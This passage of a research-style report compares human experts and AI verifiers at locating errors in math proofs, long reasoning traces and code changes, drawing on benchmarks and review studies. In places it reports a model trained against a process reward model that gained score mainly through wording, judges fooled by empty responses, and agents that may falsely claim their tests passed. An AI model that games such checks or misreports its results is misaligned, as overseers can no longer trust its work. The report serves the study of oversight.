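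Critics also accept arguments that cover only part of a claim. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that an equality held generally but proved it at only one point. The experts noticed the gap, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. It also accepted the proof by cases in which the experts had noticed a missing branch. In the study by Kong and colleagues, 66% of the flaws in proofs that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted were unjustified or false reasoning, and another 22% were structural problems such as incomplete arguments.

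Verifiers can also be too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs in that study, 94 of them because it treated a harmless omission, an equivalent formulation or an unimportant choice of notation as a real error. The strict agent that Sun tested rejected two sound solutions to Problem 10 because they divided by numbers that could be zero under the literal definition, although specialists assume by convention that those numbers are positive.

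Verifiers may be especially likely to reject correct answers to hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it rejected also fell from 68% to 17% when stronger models wrote the answers.

Some verifiers respond to cues unrelated to the mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers gave language-model judges responses that contained only a symbol, such as a colon, or a generic opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of these empty responses, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. These judges were deciding whether a response was correct, not looking for a faulty step, so the rates don't apply directly to checking the steps in a trace.

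Process reward models can have a similar weakness. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a language model to earn high scores from a process reward model. When they rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of its gain in score disappeared, which means much of the gain came from wording.

### Do repeated checks catch the remaining errors?

Running a verifier several times helps less than it might seem, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Without repeated checks, the verifier trained by Kong and colleagues accepted 81.4% of the sound proofs and rejected 77.0% of the flawed ones among 94 proofs kept out of training. They then ran it eight times on each proof and rejected the proof if any run found an error.

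The system rejected 85.0% of the flawed proofs and accepted 79.4% of the sound ones. If the checks had made unrelated mistakes, it would have rejected almost every flawed proof but accepted only 0.814⁸, or 19%, of the sound ones. The checks mostly agreed, so repeating them raised few new false alarms and caught only some of the missed errors.

Combining different models may not solve this problem either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, gave only about as much information as two independent votes would.

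### Does length hurt verifiers too?

Length seems to hurt critics, which did worse on DeltaBench's longer traces. Process reward models scored lower overall, but their scores varied less with length. He et al. attribute this to process reward models evaluating one section at a time, while critics read the whole trace before answering.

Length itself seems to be part of the reason the critics did worse on longer traces. If the only cause were subtler errors in those traces, the process reward models should have done worse too, and they did not. However, harder problems could explain some of the critics' decline, and the process reward models may have scored too low to fall much further.

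The same arithmetic of false alarms applies to verifiers as to people. From the two summary scores that Pandit and colleagues report for GPT-5's judgments of individual steps, we can work out that it was right about 94% of one kind of step and 79% of the other. If the higher figure is for correct steps, as the general pattern suggests, GPT-5 caught 79% of wrong steps and wrongly flagged about 5.7% of correct ones. On a 200-step trace with one error, those rates would produce

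199 × 0.057 ≈ 11 false alarms

and only about 6.5% of its flags would be right. This is a rough estimate, because steps in olympiad proofs are harder to judge than most steps in a trace, and 42% of the steps in that benchmark were wrong.

A verifier for long traces therefore needs a good way to review the errors it reports. When Barkallah and colleagues had their calibrator only match reported errors to steps, without reviewing them, pseudo-formalization did worse than the ordinary critic.

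## Who locates more errors in mathematics, people or verifiers?

Most published scores for step verifiers measure how often the verifier agrees with experts, so they can't show whether it finds more errors than the experts do. In the closest comparisons, people and verifiers give a verdict or a grade on whole competition proofs, most of them probably a page or two long. No published study appears to have had both people and verifiers locate errors in the same long reasoning traces.

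### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of people and verifiers should give both the same solutions to check, because scores depend heavily on the difficulty of the problems. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had people mark more than 5,000 AI-written competition proofs as correct or incorrect, then tested language models on some of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the people on 85.4% of proofs for mostly high-school problems, but on only 70.9% of proofs for problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Scores also depend on which model wrote the proof. OpenAI's o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the proofs by three other models.

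People and verifiers also need to use the same definition of an error. If people accept a skipped routine step and the verifier rejects it, the verifier will seem to raise false alarms when it is only applying a stricter rule.

A fair test would also limit effort on both sides, by giving people a time limit and verifiers a computing budget, and would report both. A person with an hour per proof should find more errors than a person with five minutes, and a verifier can run many times. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two DeepSeek systems check every candidate proof 64 times.

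The hardest condition to meet is that the answer key should come from neither side.

### Why experts can't lose

Suppose 40 of 100 proofs contain an error. An expert finds 36 of the errors, and a verifier finds 38, including the four that the expert missed. Neither raises a false alarm. The table shows what happens when the expert's labels become the answer key.

| Judge | Errors actually found | Errors found, by the expert's labels | False alarms, by the expert's labels |
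|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 36 of 40 (90%) | 36 of 36 (100%) | 0 |
| Verifier | 38 of 40 (95%) | 34 of 36 (94%) | 4 |

The verifier did better, but it gets the lower score, and its four extra discoveries count against it.

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published IMO-GradingBench in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. It contains 1,000 expert-graded solutions to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Huang and colleagues ran verifiers on it with a method that checks the whole proof, then each half, then smaller pieces, and rejects the proof if any check finds an error. They then reviewed by hand some solutions that the experts had given full marks but a verifier had rejected.

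| Verifier | Cases reviewed | Serious error the experts missed | Minor or debatable flaw | Verifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Of 30 supposed false alarms from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 combined, 17 correctly identified serious errors. The small Qwen model really did raise false alarms.

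These counts allow a rough estimate of how often the experts missed serious errors. The experts gave full marks to about a quarter of the 1,000 solutions, and GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of those, or around 38. If half of its rejections were justified, as in the reviewed sample, then about 19 of the 250, or between 7% and 8%, contained a serious error. This estimate doesn't count errors that GPT-5-mini also missed.

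The review is itself biased, because the researchers were evaluating their own method and judged each case by looking at the verifier's objection. They also concentrated on cases where the verifier was stricter than the experts. They say that when the verifier accepted a proof the experts had failed, it had usually missed the error. So strong verifiers do find errors that experts overlook, but this review doesn't show which side overlooks more.

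### Answer keys that neither side wrote

Planted errors can provide an answer key that favors neither people nor verifiers, but only if the original proof was sound and the change makes it invalid. A planted error may also be easier to find than a natural one, for example because the altered line doesn't fit the text around it.

A model can do some of the work of planting errors, which is slow by hand. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors meant to lower a proof's grade by a chosen number of points, then criticize and revise its own attempt. Experts graded 50 of the resulting proofs, and about 83% of the grades were within a point of the intended grade.

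Formal proofs can settle some disputes without relying on anyone's opinion. If a proof assistant proves that the claim in a disputed step is false, the step is wrong. If it proves that a supposed theorem is false, every proof offered for it must contain an error, although this doesn't show where. In both cases, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original claim.

Another option is repeated adjudication, in which a specialist settles each disagreement. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a careful version. The researchers fix the verifier's instructions and outputs before looking at any human labels. Annotators working blind then record the first substantive error in each rejected solution, along with its type, a short reason and their confidence. The researchers compare how well two annotators agree with each other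 and how well people agree with the verifier. But the verifier's error rates measure its decisions about whether to accept a solution, not its ability to find the wrong step.

Adjudicated labels still come from people, so an error that every annotator misses is missing from the answer key. To catch such errors, the adjudicator would also need to see the verifier's objections, mixed with the annotators' and without names.

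Barkallah and colleagues collected 109 corrected errors from research papers. This set has the opposite bias, because the papers' authors had missed every error when they first posted their work. Verifiers found about 60% of the errors, but that doesn't show that verifiers are better than people, because somebody eventually found all 109.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole proof

The Open Proof Corpus offers the most direct comparison of verdicts. Its 13 judges had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection in their countries. They judged 5,062 proofs by six models, and about a tenth went to two judges. Dekoninck and colleagues then tested models on 292 of the proofs.

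| Judge | Agreement with the human label | Same, majority of five passes | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another human judge | 90.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% | $0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% | $0.46 |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% | $0.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.6% | $0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% | $0.07 |

Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge who rejected everything would score 64%, more than GPT-4.1.

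The 90.4% is easy to misread as the accuracy of a human judge. It is the share of proofs on which two judges gave the same verdict, and when they disagreed, one of them was wrong. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, then

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

which gives *p* ≈ 5%, so a single judge is right about 95% of the time. The models' scores need the same correction, because some of the labels they disagreed with were wrong. If GPT-5 is right with probability *q* and its mistakes are unrelated to the judges', then

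0.893 = 0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* ≈ 94%, or 95% for the majority vote. On this estimate, GPT-5 was about as accurate in 2025 as a trained judge.

The judges probably didn't miss errors independently, though. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and when an error is subtle enough for one judge to miss, the other will often miss it too. The judges labeled about 57% of the proofs incorrect. If every disagreement arose from an overlooked error, a judge accepted about 0.096 ÷ (2 × 0.57), or 8%, of the flawed proofs, and more if both judges tended to miss the same errors.

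The conditions weren't equal either. The human figure comes from proofs across the whole corpus, not from the 292 test proofs. Judges could refuse proofs they found too convoluted, which probably removed some of the hardest cases for people and verifiers alike. The judges also had official solutions where these existed and, for much of the project, model-written summaries of possible problems. The official solutions probably gave them little advantage, since GPT-5 scored 89.0% with the solution and 89.3% without it.

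A verifier can judge most proofs correctly and still be unsafe to rely on. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 AI-written proofs for two hard problems from the USAMO, the American national olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven, so it was 85% accurate even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither adding a reference solution nor taking the majority of five judgments fixed this.

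A verifier's accuracy can depend as much on its setup as on the model. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one general judge agreed poorly with people on 80 solutions. Five specialized judges, which checked the final answer and particular kinds of faulty reasoning, reached an F1 of 0.93. But the solutions were development examples, so the score on new ones may be lower.

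### Grading a proof out of seven

Olympiad graders give each solution from 0 to 7 points, so they must judge how serious an error is as well as whether one exists. Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, a reference solution, marking guidelines and the solution to grade. They compared its grades with experts' grades on 840 solutions, 60 from each of 14 AI systems. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

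Those figures describe the average grades of the 14 systems, not the grades of the 840 solutions. If the grader gives one of a system's solutions three points too many and another three too few, the system's average stays the same. Experts also gave the systems between 12% and 89% of the available points on the basic problems, a range so wide that even a crude grader could put most of them in the right order. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems fell to 0.87.

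Models did much worse on single solutions. In IMO-GradingBench, they sorted each solution into one of four categories, from incorrect to fully correct, without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the same category as the experts 54.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

ProofAutoGrader accepted an invalid step in a solution that the expert gave 0 points. The solution, about four positive numbers, correctly stated that twice their sum is at least their product and also at least eight times the fourth root of their product. It then concluded that eight times the fourth root is at least the product, which doesn't follow. The numbers 20, 1, 1 and 1 are a counterexample, since their product is 20 and eight times its fourth root is about 16.9.

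In the other case, ProofAutoGrader was too harsh. An unusual geometry solution relied on a lemma that was false as written because it left out a condition. With the condition added, the rest of the proof worked. The expert gave the solution 6 points and ProofAutoGrader gave it 0. Both had located the flaw in the lemma, but they differed in how heavily they penalized it.

Luong and colleagues also suggest that the grader may notice details that people overlook, but neither of these cases is an example. The manual review by Huang and colleagues is better evidence for that claim.

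Ospanov and colleagues come closer to a neutral answer key by planting errors by hand in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They had two annotators grade the resulting 48 flawed solutions and measured agreement mainly with quadratic weighted kappa. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, but it weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

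The two annotators reached 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. The study tested 20 models, and all the models in its main comparison scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, none scored above 0.53.

The gap narrowed for some models under a procedure in which the model argues for each possible grade and then puts most of its remaining effort into the grades with the strongest arguments. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.63 this way, compared with 0.46 for its best majority vote. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.66, which was no improvement.

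Some models also graded much too generously. Kimi K2.5 gave over two points too many on average in the ordinary majority votes. *RefGrader* (2025) found that a simpler grader also overscored weak and partly correct solutions.

The study used 48 solutions to only six problems, so the difference between 0.76 and 0.66 could partly be chance. Newer models may also do better. The larger limitation is that the study scored only grades, although the researchers knew where they had planted each error. They could use the same 48 solutions to test whether people or models more often identify the step containing the error.

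### Four proofs with the right grades and the wrong steps

A verifier can give nearly the same grades as an expert without locating any error correctly. In this invented example, one proof is sound and the other three each have one planted error. Each cell gives a grade and the step the judge named.

| Proof | Planted error | Expert | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 7, none | 7, none | 7, none |
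| 2 | step 9 | 5, step 9 | 6, step 3 | 0, step 9 |
| 3 | step 4 | 2, step 4 | 2, step 7 | 0, step 4 |
| 4 | step 2 | 0, step 2 | 1, step 6 | 0, step 2 |
| Correlation with the expert's grades | | | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Errors located | | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Verifier A's grades correlate well with the correct ones, perhaps because it responds to how complete and organized a proof seems, but it wouldn't help anyone repair the proofs. Verifier B finds every wrong step, but its correlation is lower because it gives 0 to any proof with an error. Correlation also ignores constant bias, so a grader that always added one point to the correct grade would still have a correlation of 1.

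Real verifiers have a milder version of this problem. Across the 11 models Kong and colleagues tested, the share of flawed proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when the explanation also had to match the experts' notes.

People and models can also agree on a score while disagreeing about what went wrong. On graduate-level proofs in *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, a model judge gave GPT-5 82% and human experts gave it 81%. But on one topic, the experts classified the models' errors mainly as hallucinations, while the model judge attributed the same answers to a wrong algorithm. The experts didn't agree closely with each other either. In two sets of results, agreement between two experts was 0.57 and 0.52, and each expert's agreement with the model was between 0.48 and 0.64.

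### The nearest evidence on long traces

People scored higher than every verifier at judging individual steps in PRMBench, a test from early 2025. GPT-4o planted the flaws in the solutions, so the answer key didn't depend only on what a reader noticed. However, the solutions averaged only 13 steps, and today's models are much stronger.

DeltaBench has traces of the right length, but it has no published agreement rate for its annotators, so there is no human score to compare with the models' results.

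The evidence suggests that a strong model can tell whether a competition proof is correct about as well as a trained judge can, but that people are better at deciding how many points it deserves. We can't extend either result to long traces. Critic models do worse as traces get longer, but people may too, and no experiment has measured whose performance drops more.

### What each side costs

The judges of the Open Proof Corpus worked quickly. Thirteen people gave roughly 5,570 verdicts in four weeks, counting both verdicts on proofs that two of them judged. Even if all 13 had worked full time, they could have spent an average of only about 22 minutes on each verdict. The specialists who labeled Hard2Verify step by step needed 90 minutes per solution, before any review.

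At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, 22 minutes of a person's time costs $11, more than 25 times the 40 cents that Dekoninck and colleagues report for GPT-5 to check a competition proof. Human labels for DeltaBench cost $15 per long trace, enough for 37 such checks, though checking a long trace with GPT-5 would cost more than 40 cents.

Extra checks catch more errors, but partly because they lead to more rejections of every kind of proof. With one ordinary check, GPT-5-mini rejected about 66% of the flawed solutions in IMO-GradingBench and accepted 92% of those with full marks. By using up to seven checks on progressively smaller pieces, Huang and colleagues raised the share of flawed solutions rejected to 82%, but the share of full-mark solutions accepted fell to 85%. About half of the reviewed rejections of full-mark solutions turned out to be justified, so the increase in false alarms was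 probably smaller than that drop.

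## Who locates more errors in code, people or verifiers?

Unlike a mathematical proof, a program can be tested by running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with the expected one. A failed test can expose an error that readers missed, but someone still has to find the faulty line.

Programs can also pass their tests and still be wrong. In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only from a directory called "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's full path started with those characters. It would pass two obvious tests, accepting a file in that directory and rejecting one in "/home". But it would also open files in "/safedir-old", which starts with the same characters.

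### A bug in the program or a wrong step in the trace?

Finding a bug in a program is different from finding the wrong step in the reasoning behind it. Suppose a model has to sort customer orders by price and keep orders with equal prices in their original sequence. It writes in its trace that Python's sorting function may shuffle equal items, so it adds each order's position as a tie-breaker. This is false, because Python keeps equal items in sequence, but the program still passes every test because the tie-breaker doesn't change the output.

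Conversely, a model can reason correctly and then mistype a variable name. In the directory example, a trace might contain the false step "a path that starts with /safedir is inside it", and a reader who caught that step would also find the bug.

Tests therefore can't identify every error in a reasoning trace about code, just as a correct final answer can't rule out errors in a trace about mathematics. Nearly all comparisons of people and verifiers on code concern bugs in the program, so they are only indirect evidence of how well either finds errors in traces.

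### How many bugs do people find by reading?

For *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, Glenford Myers (1978) had 59 experienced professionals look for 15 known errors in a 63-statement program. Some ran tests, while others read and discussed the code in groups. Both testers and readers found only about a third of the errors on average, and individual results varied greatly. Pairs who worked separately and then pooled their findings did best.

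*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987) compared code reading with two kinds of testing on four small programs. The 32 professional programmers found more faults by reading than by testing. The 42 advanced students did not, so how well reading works may depend on the reader's experience.

In a later study of security flaws, however, more experienced reviewers were not reliably more accurate. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so the reviewers probably differed partly in how much evidence they wanted before reporting a problem.

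Reading speed seems to matter too. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analyzed records from programmers who reviewed their own work during a training course. Those who read no more than 200 lines an hour found more than half the defects in their code. But the programmers chose their own speed, so the slower readers may also have been more careful in other ways.

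People also review large code changes less effectively than small ones, according to research summarized in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The same research finds that a bug is substantially harder to spot when the reader has to consider code outside the file under review. Readers of a long reasoning trace face a similar problem when a step contradicts something many pages earlier, but a programmer can at least search for every place that uses a function.

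### Paid reviewers and critic models in 2024

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI compared paid reviewers with critic models. The reviewers came from the group of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training, and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code and consult manuals. The critics were ChatGPT with a suitable prompt and CriticGPT, a related model trained to write critiques.

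The programs were answers by ChatGPT, and the bugs came from two sources:

- **Planted bugs.** Contractors edited an answer to add a subtle bug and described it as if they had caught it in a review. They were asked to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
- **Natural bugs.** These were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a contractor had already noticed during ordinary rating work.

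Other contractors then judged whether each critique mentioned the known bug, without knowing who had written it. Both critic models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the paid reviewers did. The planted bugs should have made the test harder for the models, since contractors looked for bugs that a critic sometimes missed. The natural bugs have the opposite bias, because a person had already found each one.

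McAleese and colleagues also found that invented bugs and trivial complaints were much more common in the models' critiques than in the reviewers'. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. So although the models found more bugs, the comparison doesn't show that they were better at telling faulty code from sound code.

The reviewers' main disadvantage was that they made fewer comments. McAleese and colleagues consider this more important than gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular Python libraries, which mattered more than the difficulty of the bugs. A reviewer paid to list every suspicious line might have caught more bugs and raised more false alarms. The researchers also say some people could surely outperform the models they tested.

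The programs were short, and checking them didn't require looking through several files. OpenAI later described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can search a whole project and run code, but catching more real bugs still means raising more false alarms. Both increase when it is told to report as many findings as possible rather than only critical ones.

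### Current models on real code changes

The best recent evidence comes from CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues built from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Each of its 1,000 tasks is a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before it is merged into the main version. The median change added or removed 189 lines in total, which would take almost an hour to read at 200 lines an hour.

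Each pull request contains a known bug. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the merge and the developers fixed it. In the other half, someone reported the bug after the merge, and the researchers traced the fix back to the pull request that introduced the bug. They checked 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and possible to detect from the available information.

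An AI agent reviewed each change without being told it contained a bug, and ranked its findings by severity. Three language models then decided by majority vote whether any finding matched the known bug. The agent had to identify the particular bug, so the task is closer to locating an error than to judging the whole change.

The table shows how often the agent's first five findings included the bug. The last two columns are averages over both kinds of task.

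| Model | Bugs that reviewers caught | Bugs reported after merging | Found by the first finding alone | Findings per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 39% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 42% | 6.3 |

Across both kinds of task, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. But it wrote almost three times as many findings as Opus 4.6. If only the first finding counts, the gain shrinks from 24 percentage points to about six.

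CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms. About one in eight of Claude Opus 5's findings matched the known bug. The others could be real bugs that nobody had recorded, minor complaints or mistakes, and the difference matters to a developer who has to check six findings per change.

### Did the models beat human reviewers?

Yang and colleagues say that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the best agent. The 50% comes from the design of the benchmark, not from measuring how often people detect bugs. Reviewers had caught every bug in half of the tasks and none in the other half. If the benchmark had included 700 tasks whose bugs reviewers had caught and 300 whose bugs they had missed, people would have scored 70%.

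The figure for people and the agent together has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues calculated it as 82.1% by averaging 100% for the bugs that reviewers caught and 64.2% for the others, without having anyone review the changes with the agent's help.

Claude Opus 5 found almost two thirds of the bugs that the original review missed, so it could have prevented many of them. It also missed a fifth of the bugs that people caught. Neither figure shows how the original reviewers would have done if they had spent as long as the agent or known they were being scored.

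The selection of bugs also affects which kinds people seem to find. Yang and colleagues report that people did better than agents on maintainability problems, such as code that is hard to change later, and worse on severe bugs. But a severe bug that escapes review is likely to cause trouble and be reported, while a minor maintainability problem may never be reported. The benchmark would then include many of the severe bugs that people missed but few of the minor problems they missed, making people look worse at finding severe bugs than they are.

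Agents struggled with some of the same things as people. The odds of finding a bug were about 41% lower when the logarithm of the number of changed lines was one standard deviation higher. That would reduce a 70% chance of finding the bug to 58%. Agents were also much better at finding bugs visible in the changed lines than bugs that required knowledge of the rest of the project.

The models did considerably worse on 800 tasks from two large private company projects than on the open-source tasks. Only 23% of the bugs in the private tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks, and this difference explained about a fifth of the gap in performance. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects, including the later fixes, during training, which would inflate their scores on those tasks.

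Agents could run the code but seldom did. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%, and both spent most of their other turns reading and searching. Agents also sometimes believed a misleading comment or description of the change instead of checking what the code did, so prose can mislead automated reviewers too.

### Finding the wrong step in traces about code

For DeltaBench, He and colleagues collected long traces, averaging over 4,000 tokens, of which 373 are about programming. The best critic on these, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 of 43.1% for finding faulty sections, slightly higher than its 37.6% in mathematics. The best process reward model reached only 23.8%, perhaps because it was trained on mathematics.

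Many of the errors in the programming traces had little to do with code. Faulty reasoning was the most common type, at 21.5%, and misunderstanding the problem made up another 12.6%. Formal errors, such as mistakes in syntax or format, accounted for 16.7%, and programming errors for 11.8%. A test might show that the final program is wrong in any of these cases, but a reader would have to work backwards to discover that the model had misread the task.

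He and colleagues chose traces that probably ended in a wrong answer, so their results provide little evidence about false steps in traces that lead to programs that pass their tests, like the claim about Python's sorting function. The models they tested also date from early 2025 or before.

Coding agents produce another kind of trace, a record of their reasoning, the files they read, the commands they ran and the results. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 such records from agents working on software problems and general research questions, and people labeled the errors in each one. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at finding and classifying these errors. Newer models may do much better, but the low score suggests that finding where an agent went wrong is quite a different skill from finding a bug in a finished program.

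Unlike pure reasoning, an agent's record includes evidence from outside the model, which helps readers find errors. If the agent claims that all tests passed but the output two lines earlier shows a failure, a reader can see the contradiction without understanding the program. In a long record, though, she still has to notice both the claim and the output.

### Can human review keep up with AI-written code?

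The experiments measure what people find when they are paid to look. At work, reviewers also have to keep up with the volume of code AI tools produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

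| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment.

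Despite this, the revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, fell slightly. If reviewers had let many more bugs through, one might expect it to rise. He and his colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but it doesn't show that review kept up.

A revert happens only if someone notices a problem and chooses to undo the change. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious bug and developers revert half of those, so the revert rate is 2%. If 8% of changes had a serious bug and developers reverted only a quarter of them, the rate would still be 2%. With fewer people reading the code, bugs could take longer to find, and developers with fast AI tools may prefer to write a fix instead of undoing a change.

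He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Some of this growth may come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to count, and some of the fixes may be for old bugs. After allowing for how busy developers were, the researchers found that they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. That check covered only fixes by the same developer in the same project within two weeks of a merge.

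The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because a team can merge almost everything by checking less. The automated reviewers may have caught the bugs that people no longer looked for, but the study didn't measure how many bugs either group found.

Data from other organizations are mixed on how closely people review AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organizations, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average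 than those written by people, though the agents' changes were merged faster.

To find out whether reviewers are keeping up as the volume of code grows, a company could regularly plant known bugs in a sample of changes, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before release. This would show whether reviewers were missing more bugs, even if the revert rate stayed flat.

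## Do people find more errors when a verifier points to suspect steps?

A verifier can flag the doubtful steps in a trace, and a person can then decide which flags are right by checking those few steps instead of searching the whole trace. This helps only if the flags are right often enough and the person can tell which ones are wrong.

### What six flags are worth

Suppose a trace has 100 steps, two of them wrong, and a verifier flags six steps, one wrong and five correct. The reader from the earlier examples catches 90% of the wrong steps she checks and mistakenly marks 1% of the correct ones as wrong.

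| What she checks | Errors found, on average | Chance of finding both | Correct steps marked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps, without flags | 1.80 | 81% | 0.98 |
| 6 steps at random | 0.11 | 0.2% | 0.06 |
| The 6 flagged steps | 0.90 | 0% | 0.05 |
| The 6 flagged steps, then the rest with half her usual hit rate | 1.35 | 41% | 0.98 |

If she has time for only six steps, she finds about eight times as many errors by checking the flagged ones as by choosing steps at random. But she can't find the second error, because the verifier didn't flag it. When she reads all 100 steps, the flags can make her less careful with the 94 unflagged ones, and she then finds fewer errors than she would have without flags (last row).

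The example also assumes that she judges flagged steps as accurately as other steps. Wrong flags may fall on steps that look odd, and a critic model adds a plausible reason for each flag. If she accepted 30% of the wrong flags instead of 1%, she would mark an average of 1.5 correct steps as errors, and only 38% of her marks would be right.

Some flags are easier for a reader to judge than others. A flag on "140 + 24" in the pencil problem takes seconds to check, but a flag on a cited theorem may require looking it up. This matters because, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations make people rely less on wrong AI output only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

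Judging a critique may not be much easier than judging the original answer. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people answered mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. They were right 53.1% of the time when they critiqued a model's answers and 56.3% when they critiqued a model's critiques of those answers.

### Measured gains

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to list the flaws in short summaries of passages. Some participants saw up to eight model-written critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to detect.

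People who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws, though the critiques didn't save them time. They found 45% of the deliberate flaws, compared with 27% for people who saw no critiques, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the flaws listed with critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of those listed without, so people hadn't simply accepted many bad critiques.

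Even with help, people missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. They adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unaided people wrote in total, which means they wrote only about half that many themselves. The model's critiques may have already covered the flaws they would have found, or they may have searched less.

The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, about the length of a short reasoning trace, but each summary was at most a paragraph. The experiment therefore shows that critiques can help people check a short text against a long one, but not that they help people find a wrong step in the middle of a long argument.

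In their later experiment on code, McAleese and colleagues pre-filled the contractors' review forms with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. They often deleted comments but seldom added any.

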